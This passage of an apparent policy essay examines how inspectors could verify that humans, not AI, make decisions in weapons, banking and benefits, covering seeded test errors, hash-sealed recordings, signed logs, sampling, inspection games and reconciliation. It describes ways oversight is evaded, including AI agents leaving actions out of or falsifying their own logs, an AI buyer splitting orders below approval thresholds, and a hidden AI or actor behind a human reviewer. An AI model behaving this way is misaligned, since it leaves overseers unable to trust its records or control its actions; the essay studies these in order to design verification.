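Reviewers in between are harder to classify. One who catches half the errors passes 59% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 13 errors lowers that chance to 13%, but the careful reviewer then fails about 3% of the time. The difficulty of the errors matters as much as the pass mark. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as those in the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists would catch about nine out of 20 and fail more often than not. Inspectors should therefore test the errors on people known to be careful before setting a pass mark.

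Errors planted in the AI's recommendations to test reviewers should be rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A day full of planted errors would therefore make reviewers look more attentive than they normally are. Spreading twenty errors over a month of 4,000 decisions would measure their usual attention more accurately. The test must also include correct recommendations and count how many the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors.

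The host has to help plant the test cases, which gives it a chance to warn its staff. Inspectors can reduce this risk by working with only a few technicians, who add the cases to the normal queue. Inspectors can also give both sides a hash commitment to the list of planted cases beforehand, so that nobody can later dispute which ones were tests. In a targeting office, someone later in the process must be ready to stop a planted strike that the reviewer approves.

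A good score is evidence only about the step that inspectors tested. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US government agents had carried fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, while false images test only how well screeners read X-rays.

A more basic limit is that a high score on planted errors proves that checking happened, but not that a human did it. An office could secretly run a second AI that compares each recommendation with the file and tells the reviewer which ones to reject. This system would also catch the planted errors, perhaps more reliably than a person. Inspectors would need separate proof that a person was present and working without such help.

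### Choosing from an AI's menu

The hardest case is a diligent person who passes all these tests but chooses freely from options that an AI selected and described. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how this works in Maven, which combines intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, then proposes which unit should strike a target, with what weapon and from which direction. The commander picks a plan by clicking on the screen.

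US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. An expert quoted by Klare fears that approval could become "a mere formality", but the pace alone doesn't prove that it has. Ten officers dividing the targets between them and working seven hours a day could spend about 12 minutes on each, and the number of reviewers is not public. But even a commander who spent 12 minutes carefully comparing three plans would learn nothing about the plans that Maven left out.

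One view is that a person who chooses between options drafted by an AI has not delegated the decision. Generals have long chosen between plans drawn up by their staff, and ministers between options drafted by officials. People still regard the decision as the general's, as long as the general understands the options and can send them back. An AI may even offer a wider choice than a tired planning team would.

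The opposing view is that whoever writes the list of options makes much of the decision. An AI can steer reviewers toward one plan by listing it beside two weak ones, or through wording that contains nothing false. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the first response was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Human staff can frame options too, but they disagree with one another, and rival departments can argue against their advice. If every command post uses the same model, it may push all their choices in the same direction.

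European law offers some support for the second view. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and it argued that the bank made the decision to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Lölfing and Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* reads the ruling as covering preparatory steps, and Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) broadly reads it as treating scoring as a decision.

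A commander who often rejects the AI's top recommendation is in a different position from a bank that nearly always follows a score. The ruling does not cover a person who chooses freely among options the AI presents, so the parties have to settle in the agreement whether this counts as delegation. They could, for example, require that the person be able to see discarded options, ask for new ones and add their own.

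Tests can detect some of the ways software steers reviewers. Inspectors can have the software show three options in random order. If order has no influence, reviewers should choose each position about 33 times in 100. If they choose the first position 60 times, the order is influencing them. Inspectors can also have human planners prepare a separate menu of options for the same 50 cases and give it to comparable commanders. Suppose the two groups make different choices in 20 cases. Two teams of human planners would also produce different menus, so inspectors need to know how often those menus would lead to different choices. If they would do so in 10 cases, the AI's menu accounts for roughly the other 10.

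These comparisons are expensive, and they reveal influence only across many cases. No test can show, for a single decision, whether the AI steered the commander or convinced him with a good argument. Inspectors can more easily check whether people ever choose an option the AI didn't list. A commander who has picked from the AI's list 300 times in a row may have had excellent options every time. To find out, inspectors could plant a case in which the AI has left out the obvious best option, and see whether he asks for it.

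## Proving that a decision passed through a human without revealing it

Inspectors who sit beside a reviewer can test only the decisions made while they are there. For all the others they depend on records, which the Prover keeps and usually wants to keep secret. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, outlined a detailed proposal for such records, which the physicist Jürgen Altmann restated in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). An armed force would record every attack by a remotely operated weapon and give a treaty body only the hash codes of the recordings. Months later, the armed force would open the few recordings that the treaty body chose. The scheme is still a concept, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that it needed further research, development and testing.

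### Why the check comes after the attack

Around 40 countries have armed drones, by Altmann's count. The same drone could attack on an operator's command or on its own, depending on its software. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous attacks, because inspectors can see bomb bays and mounting points under the wings, but Altmann thinks countries won't give up armed drones soon because so many already own them.

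Inspectors would therefore have to look for a forbidden program. Altmann expects militaries to reject any inspection of their control software as much too intrusive. Even if a military allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the military could quickly upload a different version of the software. He concludes that checking in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself is "practically excluded".

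Harack and colleagues are slightly less pessimistic. A state could show that a weapon's processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. Or a chip in the weapon could report a fingerprint of the AI model loaded on it, which inspectors might be able to check even on wreckage. The first method looks technically possible, but states may not tolerate the inspections, and it will become less reliable as small processors improve. The second needs special hardware. Harack and colleagues knew of no such hardware in 2025, and it might take several years to build. Altmann's conclusion therefore holds for any agreement that states might sign soon, though better hardware could overturn it.

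Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, accepts that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical. He suggests that a treaty could instead require accountable human control of each use of force, which inspectors could check. The state would then have to produce evidence for each attack rather than prove that it lacks a secret capability, and an attack without a record would count against it. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also favours checks after the event and draws on the forensic study of drones.

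### One attack, step by step

The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. The state keeps a black box, which holds the full recording. A glass box holds only hash codes and times, and both sides know its hardware and software. In an invented example, an operator at a base controls a drone that is following a truck.

1. At 14:03:40 the operator selects the truck on his screen. The console's black box keeps the images and data he saw, a video of the console with his hands on the controls, and all commands, from just before the selection until shortly after the order to fire. It also keeps identity codes for him and his commander, which could come from physical keys that the console needs in order to work.
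2. At 14:04:05 he orders the drone to fire. The console's glass box notes the time and, a few seconds later, computes the hash code of the recording. Gubrud and Altmann call the code and time together a "use of force identifier".
3. At 14:04:06 the missile leaves the drone. A glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores its time, with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. At 14:04:10 the console sends its identifier to the drone, and the drone's glass box stores that too.
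5. Some weeks later, inspectors from the treaty body visit the base, check that the glass boxes work and copy the codes. They could also download them from a national server.
6. Eight months later, the treaty body asks for the recording of this attack and computes its hash code again.

If the new code matches the old one, nobody has altered the recording since the glass box sealed it. The order to fire came before the launch, so the order could have caused the launch. The console's identifier in the drone's box shows that the console and the drone were in contact at the time. The inspectors can then watch the video to see whether a person chose the target and gave the order. If the drone had fired by itself and the operator had pressed the button afterwards, the launch would be timed before the order, provided that nobody had tampered with either clock.

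Altmann expects the delay to last months, probably not much more than a year. The treaty body would ask about attacks picked at random or suspicious ones, such as those in which the weapon reacted faster than a human could. Armed forces routinely record their remote attacks, so he expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons.

Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack would instead send their data to the control station beforehand, and the station would compute both codes. Inspectors would then lose their second, separate source, because all the evidence would come from equipment at the state's own base. Automatic systems that shoot down incoming missiles would need an exemption, since people react too slowly to approve each shot. Gubrud and Altmann would still require a person to supervise these systems.

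### Doubts about the weapons scheme

Harack and colleagues judge that the scheme needs no speculative technology and probably only minor changes to how data moves. Their main doubt is that when the state opens its recordings, examiners will also learn things about its operations, staff and equipment that are unrelated to compliance, which a rival could use even years later. A longer delay before opening them protects the state better, but other states may then trust the scheme less.

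They also worry that a machine on patrol for months may not have room for everything it should record. Keeping the data at a military facility solves that problem, but then inspectors have to determine whether the files there are the ones the machine produced.

Harack and colleagues cite *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), on the technical and operational problems of demonstrating human control and on concerns about logging schemes like this one. It is a four-page overview of challenges and possible solutions, written for policymakers, and does not propose a system of its own.

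The need for a radio link may be the most serious military objection. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* describes doing without that link as a key incentive for making weapons autonomous. The scheme therefore works best where the enemy cannot jam signals, which is also where an armed force has less reason to cheat. Jamming could also make an honest state look guilty. If the link fails just after launch, the drone never receives the console's identifier. A treaty could let the console send it later, but then a cheating state could blame every missing identifier on jamming. Operators control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which avoids the problem.

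States could try the method before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests using it to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary who holds the codes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a similar idea, in which a state shows on its own initiative that it complies with a commitment. A state that chooses which recordings to publish will choose the flattering ones, so its evidence would be more convincing if it first gave the intermediary the codes for all its attacks and let the intermediary choose the recordings.

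### A signed loan refusal

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for weapons, but a similar scheme could work in an office. Suppose an agreement requires a person to decide every loan application, and a bank's AI recommends refusing one. The credit officer has a personal hardware key, a small device that holds a secret signing key and never releases it.

After she decides, the bank's software saves a file containing what her screen displayed, including the AI's recommendation, a list of the documents she opened, her decision and her reasons. It adds a random string to the file and computes a hash code. She touches her key, which signs the code, the decision and the time. If the bank later alters the file to claim that she saw the applicant's full accounts when she saw only a score, it will not match the code she signed.

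This works only if the key signs the file that she saw. A program could be written to display one file and send the key the hash of another. A key with its own small screen could show her the case number and the word "refuse", but not 40 pages of accounts. Inspectors would also have to examine the software that captures the screen.

Each entry in the log can include the hash code of the entry before it, forming a chain. If the bank later inserts, deletes or reorders an entry, every code after that point changes, and a rival who already holds yesterday's last code will notice. The chain also fixes the order of steps within a case. The officer could sign a provisional view before the software shows her the AI's recommendation, and sign again when she makes the final decision. An inspector who opens the case a year later can see both views and which came first. The first view shows what the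 officer thought before seeing the recommendation only if the software really withheld it until she signed.

For a loan refusal, the letter to the applicant can take the place of the missile launch that a second box detects. The system that sends these letters could print one only if there is a valid signature. It could also print the log entry's code on the letter, so that the applicant can check later that her case is in the log.

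Several people usually decide a contract award together. Each member of a procurement committee could sign their scores for the bids before seeing the AI's ranking, and the ministry could hand over hashes of the record before it announces the winner. If a losing bidder complains, a court can open the record and check that nobody has rewritten the reasons since the ministry handed over the hashes, and the other bids can stay secret.

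### One code for thousands of decisions

A bank that makes thousands of decisions a month could send its rival a code for each, but the number of codes would reveal how many decisions it makes. A Merkle tree combines any number of records into one code, called the root, but still lets the bank reveal them one at a time.

With four decisions, the bank first computes a hash code for each: *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and hashes the two results together. If H stands for the hash function, the root is

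*R* = H( H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), H(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>) ).

The bank gives *R* to its rival at the end of the month. If the rival later asks for the third decision, the bank hands over that record with its random string and the two codes *h*<sub>4</sub> and H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>). The rival hashes the record with its string to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *h*<sub>4</sub>, combines the result with the other code, and checks that the final result is *R*. The rival learns nothing about the other three decisions.

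The check stays small as the log grows, because each doubling of the log adds only one code. For a log of 4,096 decisions, the bank hands over 12 codes with the record, which total 384 bytes at 32 bytes each. For about a million decisions, it hands over 20 codes.

Harack and colleagues point out that an armed force could use a Merkle tree to commit to the records of many devices without revealing how many it operates. It could also send its codes in daily or weekly bundles, so nobody could follow its activity from hour to hour. But hiding the number makes a delegation limit harder to verify. A rival who holds only the root cannot tell whether 4,096 decisions are all the bank made or whether it made 5,000, and would need other evidence to find the missing ones.

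A hash tree can also divide a single record into parts. If a whole recording has only one hash code, the state has to hand over all of it before anyone can check it. If the sensor images, the video of the operator's hands, the times and the names each have their own code, an air force can reveal the video and keep the images secret. This would partly address the worry about what inspectors learn. But inspectors who see only the hands cannot judge whether the operator had enough information to decide.

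### Zero-knowledge proofs and proof of personhood

Zero-knowledge proofs could let the bank answer some questions about its log without opening any record. It could prove that all 4,096 decisions have a valid signature from an authorised officer, that no officer signed within three minutes of the AI's recommendation, and that no key signed more than 60 decisions in a day. Its rival would learn that these statements are true, but would not see the names or the individual times. An air force could use the same method to prove that each decision took longer than an agreed minimum, without revealing how much longer.

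Such a proof shows only that a statement matches the log. If the bank's software records false times, the proof will still pass verification.

Signatures, counts and times are relatively easy to handle because they come down to a few numbers per decision. It is much harder to prove that a commander had good grounds to attack. Harack and colleagues would ideally like a computer to check the full record of a weapon's use against the rules without any foreigner seeing the data. In 2025 they did not know how to build such a system and expected it to be extremely difficult, partly because legal rules are hard to turn into calculations.

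A proof-of-personhood credential addresses a different worry, that some reviewers do not exist. It is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not received a second one from the same issuer, without revealing who that person is. World, an identity company, has issued such credentials to millions of people since 2023 after scanning their irises. If an intelligence agency declares 22 anonymous reviewers, credentials could show that the 22 signing keys belong to 22 different people.

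Both sides have to trust the issuer, because a government that issues its own citizens' credentials can issue extra ones to people who don't exist. Inspectors could attend enrolment and count the reviewers, who might have their faces covered. But a credential shows only that a person enrolled, and its owner can later lend it to someone else or let a program use it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

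Even a perfect record of signatures does not show that anyone thought about the decisions. An officer can produce valid signatures all day by touching her key after every recommendation without opening any documents. Logging which documents she opened and for how long exposes the laziest reviewers, but the others will learn to open every document and wait. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which are costly. Checking signatures is a checklist that a computer can complete in seconds, but seeded cases and interviews are still necessary.

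The records can at least show that real control was impossible. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. If the recording shows that his screen displayed only a coloured box marked "hostile", he lacked that information, however carefully he looked.

Keys can also be used without their owners. A manager could keep ten reviewers' keys in a drawer, or a bank could build a small device that presses them. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and propose making the operator and commander personally responsible for their keys at all times. A fingerprint reader on the key makes lending harder. Inspectors can compare signatures with leave records to find keys that were used while their owners were on holiday. Neither measure helps if the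 owner puts her finger on the key whenever a program prompts her.

A hash code shows that a video has not changed since the glass box sealed it, but a video that was fake from the start can also have a valid hash code. This problem has grown since 2013, because AI can now generate convincing video of hands on a console. Inspectors could install a sealed camera that signs its own footage, and a light in the control room that flashes an unpredictable pattern. Footage made in advance would not contain the right pattern. But a state could point the camera at a screen, or use software that adds the flashes as they happen. It could also put an actor at a real console while an AI in another building chooses the targets.

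Inspectors can check an AI system's logs by running the model again, but they cannot replay a person's decision this way. Interviewing the operator is less reliable, because he may have forgotten the attack after eight months and he works for the government under inspection.

Finally, a decision may never enter the system. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body and fit it with a glass box. A bank could similarly set up its payment and letter systems to reject anything without a signature. These measures stop an employee from quietly skipping the review, but not a state that keeps unregistered drones or a bank whose managers decide by telephone and have an officer sign afterwards.

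### How long the cryptography will last

A recording needs protection for only a year if inspectors open it then, but it may need protection for decades if it is to serve as evidence in court or in a later dispute. Signatures and hash codes can both weaken over decades, for different reasons.

RSA, a common signature method, is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number that forms part of the public key. Computers and factoring methods keep improving, and a 1,024-bit key is already too short for a new agreement to rely on. By the usual estimates of key strength, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work, assuming nobody finds a much better method. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, along with the elliptic-curve signatures that many hardware keys use. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024,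 including one whose security depends only on hash functions.

Handing over hash codes early also protects old signatures. If someone learns in 2035 to forge the credit officer's signature, he still cannot simply add a forged approval to the 2027 log. The bank's rival has held that year's root hash since 2027, so he would also have to defeat the hash function.

Hash functions such as SHA-256 do not depend on factoring, so better factoring does not help to break them. Their usual weakness is collisions, in which two different files have the same code. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard. With a broken function, a cheating state could prepare two versions of a recording in advance, seal one and later present the other. A glass box could make this much harder by mixing its own random number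 into each record, because the state would not know the number when preparing the files.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, would not necessarily help someone forge a record protected by a hash code. One can write the search for a forgery as a 3-SAT problem, but for SHA-256 this takes many thousands of variables, although the code itself has only 256 bits, so even a much faster algorithm could still be slower than guessing. A result about how running time grows as problems become very large does not by itself give the time for a problem of a particular size. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because years of attempts to break it have failed. A later attempt may succeed, so an agreement that relies on hash codes for decades needs a plan for replacing them.

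To replace a hash function, the bank would rehash all its old records with a new function and give its rival the new root before anyone can break the old one. When the bank later produces a record at the rival's request, the rival checks it against both roots. The bank has to keep every original in the meantime, including any it would rather discard.

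## Sampling decisions and finding those left out of the records

Signed and sealed records can show how one reviewer handled one case, but inspectors cannot read every file of an agency that makes thousands of decisions a month. If the records contain every decision, inspectors can usually detect cheating by reading a random sample of a few hundred files, unless the cheating is rare. They need a different method to find decisions that nobody recorded.

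### How many files to read

The formula for sampling AI inference records works for human decisions too. If a fraction *f* of the recorded decisions break the delegation limit, for instance because the reviewer never opened the file, *n* decisions drawn at random all comply with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of drawing at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

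If a fraction *f* of decisions break the rule, a random sample of *n* decisions has at least a 95% chance of including a violation when *n* is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), or roughly three divided by *f*. That means sampling 299 decisions if 1% break the rule and 2,995 if 0.1% do. The total number of decisions hardly affects the required sample size unless the total is small.

Sampling saves little work when decisions are few and serious. If a ministry approved 40 arms exports in a year and left one of those decisions to AI, inspectors would have to read 38 of the 40 files for a 95% chance of finding it. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of missing an error.

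The formula also assumes that examiners recognise every violation they draw. If they recognise only half, *f*/2 replaces *f*. When 1% of decisions break the rule, 299 files give them a 78% chance of finding a violation, and they need 598 to bring it back to 95%. When 0.1% of decisions break the rule, they need 5,990 files for a 95% chance.

An inspector could plausibly recognise half of the violations in difficult records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made one careful change to each of 115 logs that AI coding tools had kept of their own work. The best of three AI models spotted 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, spotted 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Files on human decisions may be easier or harder to judge. But at the best model's rates, an inspector who read 598 files containing six violations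 would flag about three of the violations and 30 honest decisions, and someone would have to examine all 33 again before accusing anybody.

Repeating the inspection helps if the violation continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in those she checks. Her chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one year and 69% over three. The book recommends improving auditors' ability to recognise faults rather than hiring more auditors. But its formula multiplies the recognition rate by the share of controls checked, so raising either by the same proportion has the same effect. The advice therefore holds only where improving recognition costs less than checking more controls.

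Examining more files doesn't help if examiners never recognise the violation, as with a well-forged record. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar result from simulated audits of AI models. More queries improved estimates of a model's bias, but catching a developer who had substituted a false answer depended mainly on access to the model's internal workings. In human review, an interview or a seeded case is the equivalent of that deeper access.

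### Drawing the sample

As with inference records, the agency has to hand over hash codes for all its files before anyone chooses the sample. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes an International Atomic Energy Agency trial of the same sequence at a uranium fuel plant, where the operator declared the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspection would follow. The approach also requires newly declared items to stay available for an agreed time. A benefits agency could send its codes every evening and keep that day's caseworkers available for interview the next morning.

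Neither the Prover nor the Verifier should choose which decisions to sample, because the Prover would avoid its violations and the Verifier might pick the files that reveal the most secrets. For its election audits, Orange County in California lets members of the public roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number, according to its page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. A published program then uses that number and the list of ballots to select a sample, which any observer can reproduce.

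Two rival states could each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal the numbers and add them. The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to reveal as a breach, because otherwise the side that reveals second could back out of any sample it disliked. Inspectors may also want to pick some suspicious files themselves, but the formula applies only to files chosen at random.

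### Inspection games

So far *f* has been a fixed number, but a cheat chooses how much to violate and where, based on what they expect the inspector to do. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, report that the field has since spread to auditing, insurance and pollution control.

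Suppose a benefits office saves $20 of staff time whenever it lets the AI decide a claim without human review, and pays a penalty of $4,000 for each such decision that inspectors discover. If inspectors check a random fraction *s* of decisions and recognise every violation, skipping one review costs the office an average of $4,000 × *s* in penalties. This exceeds the $20 saved when *s* is above 0.5%. If inspectors recognise only half the violations, they need to check 1%, or about 42 of the 4,180 decisions that the sample declaration listed for October. This is far fewer than 299, because inspectors only need to check enough decisions to make cheating lose money on average, not enough to be nearly certain of catching it.

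Checks must be random, because an office that knew inspectors always came on the first Monday of the month could cheat safely on every other day. The inspector also needs to commit to a rate of checking. Avenhaus shows why with a model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, an inspector who cared only about revenue would save money by not checking, and passengers would then stop paying. In the model's equilibrium, therefore, some passengers still cheat. In his model of arms control, an inspector who credibly announces a strategy and keeps to it can get the other side to comply.

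Fixed quotas of inspections create another weakness. Suppose inspectors have one visit to use within two months, and an undetected violation is worth 1 to the office while a detected one is worth -1. Once the office has seen the visit, it can cheat freely until the two months are over. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a solution for games of this kind, under which inspectors should use the visit in the first month only one time in three. Even then, the office gains a third of a point on average by cheating. New START's limit of 18 inspections a year had the same flaw in principle, since after the eighteenth both sides knew there would be no more until the next year. Drawing a sample every week at the same rate avoids this problem.

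Monitoring that is sufficient to deter cheating can also leave a rival badly exposed if someone cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. In one example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, but an advance attempted anyway succeeds 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what the two countries would agree to pay for. The payoffs are illustrative and the model does not cover delegation, but there too, enough checking to deter violations may be too little to catch most of those attempted. Checking 1% of decisions may be enough for housing claims, but it would be reckless for control of a missile force, where a single successful violation could be irreversible.

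### Why a sample cannot show that the records are complete

All these calculations concern decisions that appear in the records. Financial auditors face the same limit when they test whether recorded sales happened by drawing entries from the books and looking for the evidence behind them. This test cannot find a sale that nobody entered, so they also start from other evidence and check whether the books include the transaction. The PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales and from later payments to find unrecorded purchases. International auditing standards use "occurrence" to mean that recorded transactions happened and "completeness" to mean that every transaction that should have been recorded was.

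Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an organisation's own log cannot show that it is complete. For example, an AI agent might send three emails in March, all with a person's approval, or it might also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict and can never safely confirm that a person approved every email. Signatures do not help, because the logged entries are genuine in both cases.

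Hash chains are good at exposing later changes to a log, but they don't reveal what was omitted or falsified when the log was written. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a check of a chained log detected the deletion of an entry in all 100 trials. Dai and colleagues made a coding tool falsify its log as it wrote it, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The tool's own hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

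A separate record that the tool could not alter exposed all 28. In a larger test, which fixed the rules for comparing the two records in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. This method should also work for human decisions if someone outside the agency keeps a second record of what the agency did.

### Working back from effects

Reconciliation starts from something that happened in the world and demands the human approval behind it. The pairings below are illustrative.

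| Effect | Record to start from | Approval to match | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit payment stopped | The bank's list of payments | A caseworker's signed decision | Payments also end when a tenant dies or moves |
| Building permit issued | Permits that builders show to lenders | An official's signature on that permit | A refused permit leaves nothing to show |
| Missile fired | Stock counts at the depot | The operator's and commander's sealed record | The armed force usually does the counting |
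| Price changed | Receipts from customers | A manager's approval of the price, or of the rule that set it | One approved rule may set a million prices |

The approval has to be detailed enough to match a particular effect. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording that an action took place from recording enough to reconstruct it. A signature under "supplier payment" could cover any transfer, so the approval needs to include the recipient and the amount to tie it to a single payment.

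In the sample declaration, the agency reported stopping 1,160 housing benefits in October. If the bank's list shows that 1,204 payments ended, 44 cases need explaining. Some tenants will have died or moved away. The agency must find a caseworker's decision for each of the others. If the list is too long to check in full, inspectors can draw 299 ended payments from it and use the same formula as before.

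Refusals are harder to trace because they produce no payment, so inspectors have to count the applications received. Suppose the agency began October with 400 open applications and received 9,000 more. If it granted 6,100 and refused 3,020, then 280 should still be open. If inspectors find only 150 in the queue, 130 are unaccounted for, perhaps because software rejected them before they reached the log.

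American election officials reconcile ballot counts in a similar way. Democracy Fund's *Knowing It's Right, Part Four* (2021), a guide to ballot accounting, calls this accounting critical to valid post-election audits because the reconciled counts give auditors the list they sample from. Inspectors checking a limit on delegation should likewise reconcile the totals before they sample.

Inspectors should also look for recorded approvals that had no effect. An agency with 40 violations among 4,000 decisions could add 36,000 invented approvals with perfect paperwork. This would cut the violation rate from 1% to 0.1%, so inspectors would have to review about ten times as many decisions to find the same number of violations. The invented approvals would not match any applicant or payment.

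Inspectors can also compare the number of AI recommendations with the number of approved decisions. The agency declared 4,180 decisions, 610 of them made without any AI output, which leaves 3,570 that involved AI. If the model's log contains 7,000 recommendations to refuse or stop a benefit, inspectors should ask what happened to the other 3,430. Caseworkers may have rejected them, or the software may have run several times on the same case. If neither explains the gap, some recommendations may have taken effect without anyone's approval. The comparison cannot reveal a secret parallel system, because that system's outputs would never reach the declared log.

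Checking for gaps in numbering is an easier way to find missing decisions. If the agency numbers its decision letters from 1 each month and inspectors have every letter except 2,107 to 2,140, the agency must account for the missing 34. If it declares a total of 4,180 letters but a tenant has received number 5,900, the total is wrong. These checks work only if each case gets a number before anyone can hide it, for instance when the application arrives, because a decision that was never numbered leaves no gap.

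### Honest gaps and dependent witnesses

A mismatch between an agent's log and another record doesn't prove cheating. Dai and colleagues found that one widely used coding tool, running unmodified, left some of the AI's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. In Zhao's example, the company's mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log only three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

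Parties have to agree on what a missing record means. Zhao would call such a case undecidable and name the record that could settle it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must look for other evidence if counting the missing items as errors would change their conclusion. The auditors' rule is safer between rivals, because a party that faces no penalty for losing files has a reason to lose them. A fair version would let the Prover offer substitute evidence, and would treat missing records as a violation only if they were frequent or suspiciously concentrated in one kind of decision.

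The bigger problem with reconciliation is that the second record must come from someone the Prover does not control. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. A company's bank, customers and suppliers can usually provide such evidence. But a government may own the bank and the postal service, and an army counts its own missiles. Reconciliation is therefore probably strongest for companies and weakest for armed forces, unless resident inspectors keep their own count at the depot.

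### Decisions that leave nothing to match

Some decisions have no separate effect for an inspector to start from. For example, an AI might choose which 2,000 of 30,000 claimants an agency investigates for fraud. Each investigation leaves a file that a caseworker can properly approve, but the choice of whom to investigate may not be recorded anywhere. The same is true when an AI's advice persuades a general to defend one valley rather than another, or a company's directors to abandon a product they had not announced.

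Inaction is even harder to detect. A safety regulator that relies on AI may never inspect a dangerous factory, and no document will show that anyone decided against it. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally does not suit controls that leave no documentary evidence.

An agreement can require records of some choices that would otherwise leave none. It could require a named official to approve the list of investigation priorities every month and to give a reason for each application left undecided after 30 days. It could also require the regulator to sign a yearly list of the factories it chose not to inspect. Inspectors could sample these documents, but the official may be signing a ranking that the AI wrote. Strategy often forms over months of conversation, so requiring a signature at every stage would be unworkable.

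### Splitting one decision into many

A party can also evade the agreement while recording every decision, by splitting large decisions into steps too small to require human approval. If a person must approve any purchase above $100,000, an AI purchasing agent can buy $450,000 of equipment without approval by placing five orders of $90,000, all of which appear in the log.

Inspectors can add up orders by supplier, purpose and month to find purchases that may have been split to stay below the agreement's threshold. The agreement should define the covered decision as the combined purchase. American law addresses a related problem by making it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid the report that banks must file above $10,000. That offence depends on intent, which inspectors would struggle to prove against a state. A rule that combines all orders from one supplier within 90 days needs no proof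 of intent, though it will also catch some innocent purchases.

The combined effect of many decisions is harder to work out than a sum of money. An AI might move a patrol ship closer to a disputed island, switch on its radar, send a drone ahead and put a nearby base on alert. An agreement could reasonably let software make each of these decisions. Together they may leave the commander with little choice but to fight, although no single record contains a decision to risk a battle.

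Game theory offers limited help when authority is delegated through steps that are each permitted, because an inspector can watch every step and find no violation. Von Stengel's model covers violations that add up, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material until there is enough for a bomb. Under its assumptions, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so he does not need to know the number. But each theft in the model is illegal by itself, so an inspector who arrives at the right moment will catch it.

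Inspectors can instead pick a large outcome, such as the ship's confrontation at the island, and trace the steps that led to it. They would ask when a person considered the whole course of action and could still have stopped it. If nobody can name such a moment, the AI may have made the decision in pieces. This works only for outcomes that inspectors recognise as important, and it is harder if the steps are spread over years while delegation slowly increases.

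## Using AI inspectors to read a rival's confidential files

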